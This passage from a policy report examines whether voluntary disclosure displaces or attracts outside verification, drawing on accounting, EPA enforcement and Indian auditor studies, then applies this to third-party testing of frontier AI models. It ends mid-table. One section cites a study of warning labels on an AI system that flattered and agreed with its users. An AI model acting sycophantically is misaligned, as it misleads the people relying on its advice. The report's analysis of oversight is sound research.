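These results support the confirmation hypothesis only if the new auditors were stricter. Frankel and his co-authors cite earlier research that suggests they were, since it found them about four times as likely as other companies' auditors to reveal a fraud dating from 2001 or 2002. But many Andersen partners and staff moved to the new audit firms and kept their clients. Blouin, Grein and Rountree, who could identify the clients that had followed their old audit team, found no clear evidence that reporting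 quality improved after the forced change. However, the published version by Frankel and colleagues (2022) found that disclosure increased most at the former Andersen clients whose reporting had improved most. This fits the hypothesis and would be surprising if the audits had made no difference.

Former Andersen clients also had a special reason to reassure investors after Enron. The 2017 paper points out that the first wave of extra disclosure came before these companies switched auditors, so it is included in the baseline. This addresses the immediate reaction to the scandal, but not a need for reassurance that lasted into 2003.

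The Andersen study shows that better verification probably leads to better disclosure, but an AI developer's critics usually want to know whether disclosure leads to better verification. The evidence on audit fees is closer to that question, because firms that forecast more also spent more on their audits. But listed companies must be audited anyway, so the forecasts can at most have affected how thorough the audits were. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure* extends the research beyond the United States and argues that audits matter more to voluntary disclosure in countries with stronger institutions.

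Ball and colleagues warn against applying their result to other voluntary disclosures, "particularly non-financial disclosures". Audited earnings directly confirm or refute an earnings forecast, but they provide little evidence about whether a company's factories are safe or its products well designed. AI developers' safety disclosures are almost entirely non-financial.

### Analysts and sustainability raters

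Financial analysts provide some outside scrutiny of companies by studying them and publishing forecasts, although they cannot inspect a company's books as an auditor can. In 1996 Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm found that companies with more informative disclosure had more analysts following them, and that those analysts' forecasts were more accurate and closer together. This is one of the few accounting results in which disclosure appears to attract scrutiny. But it is a correlation, and they measured disclosure using analysts' own ratings. Analysts might rate a company's disclosure highly partly because they like to follow that company.

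Lang and Lundholm's work also offers weak evidence of substitution. According to Frankel and colleagues, analysts rated a company's other disclosures lower when its earnings figures were more informative about its value. One explanation is that these companies have less to add.

In 2014 Karthik Balakrishnan and colleagues studied how companies respond when they lose analyst coverage for unrelated reasons, such as the closure of a brokerage firm's research department. The companies gave more timely and informative earnings guidance in response, and their shares became easier to trade. This matches the theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen, which predicts that a loss of outside research leads to more disclosure when disclosing is costly.

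The two findings are compatible. Disclosure may attract analysts by making a company easier to study, while a company that loses its analysts has to supply more of the information itself. But comparing companies at a single point in time would show only the net effect. If AI developers whose models attract few outside testers published longer system cards to compensate, long cards could wrongly appear to drive testers away.

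Sustainability reports are closer to AI safety disclosures, since they cover non-financial matters and many of their claims are vague. Companies can pay an outside firm for assurance, a review of whether the report is reliable. Roger Simnett, Ann Vanstraelen and Wai Fong Chua studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published such reports between 2002 and 2004. They found that assurance was more common among companies with a greater need to make their reports credible and build a reputation. Some companies therefore invite verification voluntarily, but the ones that most need a check may not be the ones that most want to look credible. The study also could not show that publishing a report caused a company to seek assurance, because every company in it had published one.

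More disclosure does not necessarily help outsiders agree. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that agencies rating companies on environmental, social and governance matters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. This held when they followed the same companies over time and when they studied changes in disclosure brought about by new laws. The agencies disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies.

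A likely reason is that the raters had no common standard for interpreting the new information. Suppose a company publishes no figures on workplace injuries, and two raters both assume it is average for its industry. The company then reports that injuries fell by 20% but remain above the industry average. One rater raises its rating because injuries fell, while the other lowers its rating because they are still above average. Disclosure has led both raters to examine the company more closely, but a reader who wants to know whether the company is safe may be no better off.

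### Firms that report their own violations

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy to encourage companies to find and report their own violations. A company that discovers a violation through its own auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can escape the punitive part of the fine. It still has to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations that follow a recent one and violations that caused serious harm.

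Disclosure could raise or lower an inspector's interest in a site, because it reveals that the site broke the law but also that someone there was looking for problems and willing to report them. The EPA was inconsistent about which mattered more. It suggested on its website that self-policing could make formal investigations "unnecessary", but insisted in other documents that company audits did not replace inspections.

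Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, examined about 631,000 US facilities subject to hazardous-waste rules. Only 325 reported a violation in 2001. Stafford estimated that disclosure reduced a facility's chance of inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average.

Directly comparing facilities that disclosed with those that did not would have been misleading, because inspectors tended to have other reasons to visit the ones that disclosed. Stafford instead used differences between state laws. Some states protect companies from civil penalties if they report their own violations, which makes reporting more attractive but should not affect whether a site needs an inspection. If those states were also more lenient in other ways that the data do not capture, the method would exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Because so few facilities disclosed, the study provides stronger evidence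 that inspections fell than of how much they fell.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied the same policy among facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had reported violations with others in the same industry with identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, and followed each group for up to five years. Inspections fell by 17% at the facilities that disclosed, compared with those that did not.

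The two studies disagree about which facilities benefited:

| Past record | Stafford: yearly chance of inspection without disclosure | Stafford: chance after disclosure | Toffel and Short: change in number of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% | −17% |
| Good | 1.57% | 0.12% | −23% |
| Poor | 15.33% | 0.08% | No detectable change |

Stafford's percentages are for a typical facility in each group. They imply that one disclosure could almost cancel the effect of past violations on how often a facility is inspected. Toffel and Short, however, found that inspectors kept visiting facilities with poor records as often as before. Both could be right, since the studies covered different laws and Stafford looked only one year ahead. But Toffel and Short compared facilities with similar recent histories and followed them for longer, so their smaller estimate is the safer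 guide to the lasting effect.

Interviews suggest that inspectors interpreted disclosures differently. One EPA inspector told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported its own violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that made one mistake was probably making others. A former EPA attorney said that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". On average, though, disclosures seem to have reassured inspectors, at least about facilities with clean records.

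### Whether fewer inspections were deserved

A fall in inspections does no harm if the facilities that disclose are safer. Inspectors have limited time, so skipping a careful company lets them visit a careless one. The published version of the study, by Toffel and Short (2011), describes regulators shifting resources away from companies that disclosed, so the total amount of checking may not have fallen. In this report's terms, disclosure substituted for verification at the companies that disclosed, while other companies may have been checked more.

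Violation counts are a poor measure of whether facilities deserved fewer inspections, because inspectors cannot find violations at sites they do not visit. So the 2008 paper also looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. After disclosure, these fell by 20%, a drop of about 0.35 from an average of 1.7 a year. The improvement, like the reduction in inspections, appeared only at facilities with clean records. Inspectors seem to have eased off at roughly the right facilities, and in 2011 Toffel and Short concluded that the reduction was warranted.

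This conclusion depends on figures that facilities reported themselves to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. If some facilities reported less carefully once inspectors came less often, their record would improve even if their actual releases stayed the same. The study has no independent measurements that could rule this out.

Companies might also disclose small violations to draw attention away from large ones. Stafford cites Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that over 90% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught, and found that companies used it more for violations of reporting rules than for serious breaches of emissions limits or permits. A factory that disclosed a late form could then receive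 fewer inspections, so inspectors would be less likely to find a leak.

In Stafford's theoretical model, regulators keep a list of facilities to inspect often, and a facility can get off the list by passing an inspection or disclosing a violation. If disclosing is cheaper than controlling pollution, some facilities will disclose to leave the list and then pollute more. The data do not show that any company did this. Any such problem was also small in 2001, when 5 in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities disclosed a violation and almost 90% had gone five years without an inspection.

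The terms that regulators offer appear to affect how companies behave. Guerrero and Innes compared US states between 1989 and 2003 and found that limited legal protection for companies that audited themselves tended to reduce both pollution and enforcement. Broader immunity increased pollution, and inspections also rose. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Jodi Short reports that companies promising to police themselves do better under certain conditions, and that monitoring them works better than warning them. If this is right, regulators who reward such promises with less monitoring could weaken the behaviour they are rewarding.

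### Pledges to pollute less

The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to make a public pledge instead of reporting a violation. It began in 1991 and aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA invited more than 10,000 companies, and nearly 1,300 joined. Each had to file a plan for reducing its releases, but nobody could enforce these plans, just as nobody could enforce AI developers' early safety frameworks.

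The EPA promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", with no extra scrutiny for companies that refused and no relief for those that joined. Innes and Sam tested this promise in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008), using data on 319 manufacturing companies and their 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that by 1995 joining reduced the number of inspections at a facility by 37% and its chance of being inspected at all by 26%. They also estimated that joining reduced the chance of an enforcement action, such as a notice of violation, by 44%.

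The unadjusted figures show a smaller effect. A participating facility's chance of an inspection in a given year fell from 32% before the programme to 30% during it, while the chance at other facilities rose from 25% to 28%. The average number of inspections rose by about the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam argue that inspections of large companies were increasing at the time and that participants were much larger, so participants' inspections would have risen faster without the programme. This explanation is plausible, but it means much of the estimated 37% comes from the statistical adjustment. Since participants started with more inspections, the gap might also have narrowed somewhat without the programme.

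Companies appear to have expected the relief. A recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join, according to Innes and Sam. They found no evidence that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers. The public would hardly have known who had joined, since even researchers had trouble getting the names, so companies may have cared most about how regulators saw them.

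Researchers disagree about whether participants deserved lighter scrutiny. Innes and Sam estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in its first year. An earlier study had put the effect below 19%, and another found no effect after accounting for the general decline in pollution. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) compared individual facilities instead of whole companies and found that participants cut releases significantly faster, though they qualified the size of the effect. The evidence that inspectors relaxed is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that participants' reductions justified it.

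Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association, shows why a pledge alone does not justify less scrutiny. The association required members to adopt safety and environmental codes, but in the early years it did not require outside certification or punish members that fell short. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly. They attributed this to the lack of sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes. The study did not measure inspections, so it cannot show whether Responsible Care reduced scrutiny.

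Toffel and Short offer a reason self-reporting might be more informative than joining a programme of this kind. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones have a strong reason not to send it. Almost any company can adopt a code of conduct, but admitting a violation invites attention that a company with more to hide might prefer to avoid. Self-reporting was still an imperfect signal, since companies with poor records also reported violations and did not improve. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's report of a failed safeguard is better evidence of working internal controls than a published commitment, though outsiders would still need to know the developer's past record, and few developers have a long one.

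### Why the two records differ

An auditor examines a listed company's accounts every year whether or not the manager has made a forecast, so a confident forecast cannot prevent the audit. A more specific forecast is also easier to prove wrong. An environmental inspector, by contrast, can usually choose which sites to visit and may know about a disclosure before deciding. The disclosure can then affect whether an inspection happens, much as a public announcement can displace investors' own research in the economic models.

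The checks also differ in how closely they match the claim. Audited earnings measure the same quantity that the manager forecast. A company that reports a paperwork violation gives inspectors only indirect evidence about the rest of the site. No later figure will show whether they were right not to inspect it, so they may discover a mistake only after an accident.

Most AI safety claims are more like the second case. If a developer says that the risk of a catastrophe is low, a year without one is little evidence for the claim, because a catastrophe-free year would be the most likely outcome even if the risk were several times higher. Some narrower claims could work more like earnings forecasts. A developer could predict how its next model will perform on a particular dangerous task, and an outside evaluator could run the test when the model is ready. The prediction would have the same effect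 as an earnings forecast only if the evaluator ran the test regardless of what the developer had predicted.

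## Experiments on how people and auditors respond to voluntary claims

Companies in the accounting and environmental records chose whether to disclose. Experimenters avoid the resulting selection bias by randomly assigning who sees a claim or who audits a factory. Survey experiments are somewhat less realistic, though, because participants read a short description and have little at stake.

In these experiments, people were often too trusting when nothing was disclosed, and voluntary action by companies usually weakened support for regulation. A field experiment in India found that audits can be badly misleading when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

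### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news, as unravelling requires. In the game, a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

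The researchers also asked players what they expected each other to do. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and the senders' expectations were right on average. Withholding bad news therefore looks more like a sensible response to trusting receivers than a mistake.

A minority of trusting readers can keep some bad news hidden. Return to the market with qualities from 0 to 100 and free, verifiable disclosure. Suppose that a share n of buyers wrongly assume a silent firm is average and value its product at 50. The other buyers correctly value it at t/2, where t is the quality below which firms stay silent. If the price is the average of these valuations, the cutoff is:

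t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2, so t = 100n/(1 + n)

If a fifth of buyers are trusting, firms below about 17 stay silent. If half are, firms below about 33 do.

People who read about AI safety get little of the feedback that receivers in the experiment needed. If a system card omits a test, its readers rarely learn what the result was or would have been. Independent verification could supply some of this feedback, because each bad result an evaluator uncovers gives readers a reason to be warier of the next omission. If so, a disclosure that replaces independent checks also removes feedback that would teach readers to notice its gaps. The experiment did not test this.

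### Voluntary action and support for regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies join voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This suggests that a shared commitment by all the leading AI developers might reduce pressure for laws more than one developer's safety framework would.

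The quality of a voluntary initiative also seems to matter. For *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2020), Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland, where a national referendum had raised the question of how companies should behave abroad. About 60% supported state intervention at the outset. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

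This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the public does not accept just any promise. It may also give companies a reason to invite checks. If outside monitoring helps make an initiative credible, a company that wanted to weaken public pressure for new laws would do better to accept monitoring than to publish a pledge alone.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of whether people become more or less supportive of a law after companies voluntarily adopt the practice it would require. Support might fall if people decide that companies are already dealing with the problem, or rise if they realise for the first time that there is a problem. Companies' announcements of changes sometimes increased support for the law, and the effects depended on people's political orientation. A developer's report on its model's ability to help build weapons could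 similarly alert readers to a danger they had not considered.

Support for regulation is an imperfect proxy for demand for verification. The two overlap because many regulations require inspections. But if a factory promises to halve its emissions, a voter might decide that a legal limit is no longer necessary and still want an inspector to measure the emissions. A survey would show a fall in support for regulation, even though the voter wants as much checking as before, or more. Demand for verification can also fall while support for regulation stays the same. A legislator who had planned to require outside audits of AI developers might settle for a law that requires only published reports, and would still count as a supporter of regulation.

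The surveys also focus more on companies' conduct than on their statements about their products. A sincere pledge to pollute less reduces the expected harm, so people have good reason to want less regulation. A system card mostly describes dangers and safeguards that would exist without it. The findings therefore apply better to safety frameworks, which contain commitments, than to system cards.

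### Labels and trust in AI

Surveys about AI suggest that a safety disclosure could affect demand for regulation by changing how risky people think AI is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people across seven countries preferred, on average, government authority over AI to private authority. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more likely to support regulation. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

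If these correlations are causal, a system card that made readers trust its developer would have little effect on their support for regulation, but one that convinced them the risk was low could weaken it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers some evidence for the second effect, since its results suggest that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention. Neither survey tested the effect of a disclosure.

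An experiment on warning labels shows that a short statement can have only a weak effect on people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three labels, disclosing that the system was an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and what effect this could have.

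The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The sycophancy label reduced trust in the system's morality by 0.18 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it at about the 43rd percentile of the group that saw no label. It reduced trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and several effects fell below it. The more severe label was not clearly more effective, and the labels had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. Measuring only trust would therefore have overestimated how much the labels changed behaviour. These labels were warnings, and people may respond differently to reassurance.

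Certification labels are closer to safety claims, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper about automated investment advisers, cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", where a label can raise trust in a system that people consider untrustworthy but adds nothing once they trust the system enough. If this is right, an audit seal would raise public trust in an unknown developer more than in a well-known one. The leading companies would gain little public trust by paying for a seal, although they might want one for other reasons.

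People also care who awards the label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, trust seemed to depend most on the responsible authority and on people's own experience of using a system. One interviewee thought users should do the certifying. Personal experience is a reasonable guide to whether a chatbot writes good emails, but a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a pathogen, so people have to rely on the certifier for dangers of that kind.

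### Auditors whom the factories choose and pay

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how far readers can rely on a certifier that works for the company it certifies. They ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and send the readings to the regulator.

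The rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

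The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

| Feature | Usual system | New system | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random | None |
| Pay | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees | None, but extra income alone does not explain the results |
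| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced | Tentative: auditors reported more accurately at plants under the usual system after a re-check |
| Accuracy bonus | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees | Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor, and the fixed fee covered the cost of real measurements. Re-checks made false readings risky, and the bonus gave auditors a direct reason to be accurate. The researchers expected the changes to reinforce one another. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and re-checks would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

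Re-checking a fifth of the readings can deter a lot of cheating. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one invented set will be re-checked.

Near the end of the second year, the same independent engineers re-checked plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

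Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Changing who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone re-checked their work probably achieved much more than better qualifications or stricter vetting would have.

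Counting audits would not have revealed any of this. In the second year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 64% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The new system also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. Capping extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give evidence that those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits gave plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was prepared to act on the results.

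The experiment shows that a check may be worth little when the company controls it. It did not test whether voluntary disclosure leads to checks, because the audits were compulsory. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI evaluators, who often publish under their own names and do not all take fees from developers. The reform would also be hard to copy for some AI claims. In the experiment, engineers could return within a couple of weeks and take the same reading in the same place. A second evaluator could likewise rerun a test if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low" is not a single reading that someone can repeat, and two honest reviewers could disagree about it.

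### Expert readers

None of these experiments studied the experts who do most of the checking of AI safety claims. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues came closest, with activists and officials who presumably knew more about environmental policy than the average voter. Modest voluntary programmes still reduced these participants' support for regulation. US environmental inspectors also visited companies less often after the companies reported their own violations. Expertise therefore does not seem to prevent voluntary disclosure from displacing checks.

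The laboratory findings on silence probably apply less well to experts. Someone who reads every system card knows which tests developers usually report and can notice when one is missing. But experts rarely see the missing result either, so they may still misjudge how bad it is.

Trust may also matter less to an expert deciding whether to run a test. A researcher may test a claim that is probably true because refuting it would be worth publishing. Experiments on public trust are therefore a poor guide to whether experts will check claims uninvited. They are more relevant to how voters and legislators might respond, and so to whether evaluators get the money and legal powers they need for deeper checks.

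### An experiment that would measure demand for checks

None of these AI studies tested whether a developer's safety claim makes people want fewer outside checks. A direct experiment could give participants money and ask them to decide whether to rely on an AI model. One group would see no safety claim, and the others would see a vague assurance, a specific claim with a test that outsiders can repeat, or a specific claim that only the developer can test. Participants could pay for an independent check before deciding, and would lose money if they relied on an unsafe model. The main outcome would be the share who paid for a check. The researchers could also make some claims false at random to see whether people had stopped checking claims that needed checking.

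Such a study would need about 385 people in each group, or roughly 1,540 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who pay. That is feasible with members of the public but hard with AI evaluators. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take about 90 people in each group, which might be possible with a broader set of professionals, such as insurers and corporate buyers.

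A developer could instead run a field experiment on actual checks. It might publish the materials needed to repeat its tests for a random half of its claims, then count the outside tests of each half over the next six months. But testers might switch from the claims without published materials to those with them. Suppose outsiders would have run ten tests on each half anyway, and publishing the materials draws five tests away from the other half. The developer would count 15 tests against five and might conclude that publication had tripled checking, when the total was still 20. Randomising whole model releases would reduce this problem, but it could take years to have enough releases for a useful comparison.

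## Counts of who tests frontier models and what follows

Until someone runs such experiments, most of the evidence about AI developers will come from researchers counting what is in public documents. These counts can show how much outside testing accompanies safety disclosures and how often companies visibly act on the results. The counts are weaker evidence about cause because most cover a single point in time.

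### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, traces the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average about two per card, and the same outside evaluators recur across developers.

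System cards can therefore coexist with some outside testing, but the mapping cannot show that cards attract it. A developer can cite only tests done before the card came out, so none of the 166 outside evaluations was a response to the card that cites it, though earlier cards might have prompted some of them. The mapping also omits tests that outsiders run after a model's release, unless a later card mentions them.

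The 68% also depends on how much testing developers do themselves. If a card cites four internal tests and two outside ones, the outside share is 33%. If the developer adds four internal tests to its next card, that share falls to 20%, and the developer could look less open even though outsiders did as much testing as before.

A much larger collection of test results gives a different picture. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 102,000 published results on benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can use to compare models. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was usually an outsider, so the figure does not mean that 98% of developers' results went unchecked. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents,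 which test whether a model can carry out multi-step tasks.

Only 180 of the pairs had results from both the developer and an outsider, the closest these data come to a check on a published figure. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences probably reflect random variation or differences in how the organisations ran the test, so they do not show that developers inflated their scores. But they suggest that repeating a test is often informative. Benchmarks are among the easiest tests to repeat, and little can be learned from these figures about tests that require an unreleased model or hazardous information.

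### Who pays the outside evaluators

The ICML paper found that some evaluators receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Funding for the field also comes from a small group of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. The map includes only links that evaluators and funders disclose, so payments from developers could be more common than it suggests.

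Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives examples of such links. Epoch, a research group that tests AI models, lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clients. It developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI and evaluated a mathematics system on it for Google DeepMind. METR also paid Epoch to build a software engineering benchmark. Epoch's list is unusually informative, although it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

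The terms of payments like these determine whether they compromise an evaluator. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to use evaluators that do no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator paid a fixed fee could meet this standard, but one that also sold the developer a large data service probably would not.

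Concentrated philanthropic funding creates a different problem from the one in Gujarat, where each plant paid its own auditor and wanted a passing result. A foundation has no product to sell, but if a few foundations pay for most of the work, their priorities determine which dangers get attention, and several evaluators could be affected at once if one foundation withdrew. A small field also limits how much any disclosure can achieve. If every qualified evaluator is already busy, a more informative system card may change what they test without increasing the amount of testing.

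### Whether outsiders cover what developers leave out

Disclosure might matter less if outsiders tested whatever developers ignored. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined this for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content. They compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

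| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "we check for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little explanation of the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context |

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Outsiders scored higher on all seven subjects, but the sampling method favoured them. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a study that ignored bias, for example, would not have been in the sample for bias, while a developer's report that ignored it scored 0. The averages are therefore better evidence that developers leave a lot out than that outsiders are more than three times as thorough. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

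Outsiders filled some of the gaps, providing much of the detailed work on bias, harmful content and differences in how well models perform across groups of people, all of which they can study by using a model. They could do far less about matters that a model's answers don't reveal. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the treatment of data workers and moderators, and there was almost no outside work on the subject. On environmental costs, Meta's reports averaged 2.75 in a sample of developers, while Anthropic's averaged 0. Outsiders cannot reliably calculate a model's emissions without figures such as the computing power used to train it.

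For subjects of this second kind, verification depends on disclosure, because if a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have neither a claim to test nor the data to make their own estimate. Many safety claims are of this kind, including those about unreleased models or about how well a company follows its own rules. Where ordinary access is enough, outsiders can study a model without any disclosure. But if the developer never mentioned bias, a study of bias in its model adds missing information and does not verify a claim.

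Outside coverage did not appear to be the reason developers left these subjects out. Of ten people interviewed from organisations that build models, one said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are.

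The study does not show whether the same division of labour applies to catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues (2025) excluded evaluations done with developers' cooperation, including those by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

### Disclosure over time and between companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to track disclosure over several years. It scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about building, testing and distributing their main models, so it covers much more than safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

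Much of that fall could come from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The team added 55 new ones, adapted the rest from old ones, and made several stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less with the index. According to the research team's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of invited companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% agreed in 2025. Lyon and Maxwell's model would predict this drop if companies expected harsher scoring, but those that declined gave other reasons. One said its staff were too busy, and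 another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

On the indicators closest to safety, companies tended to publish the results of their risk evaluations, but only some let outside evaluators assess a model before release. One would expect this if publishing results is less of a burden on a company than accepting outside tests.

The index also provides some of the clearest evidence that scrutiny can lead companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, after seeing their provisional scores, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and these changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

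Disclosure under promises to governments has been equally uneven. In 2023 and 2024, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to let outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses and to report publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

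A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish any. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the 16 also do little model development, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, compared with about 17 months for the first seven companies.

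The spread still suggests that a public promise does not reliably give outsiders something to check. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the researchers could test only whether companies had published evidence of compliance. High scores, like low ones, may not reflect actual compliance, because a company could document a practice well but carry it out badly.

Newer evidence on whether fuller disclosure brings outside audits is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that by September, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

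### What companies do after an adverse finding

A check makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies do so. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in several steps:

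| Group of findings | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,120 | Any distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse | 211 | Empirical evidence about an identifiable model or developer that may reveal a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks |
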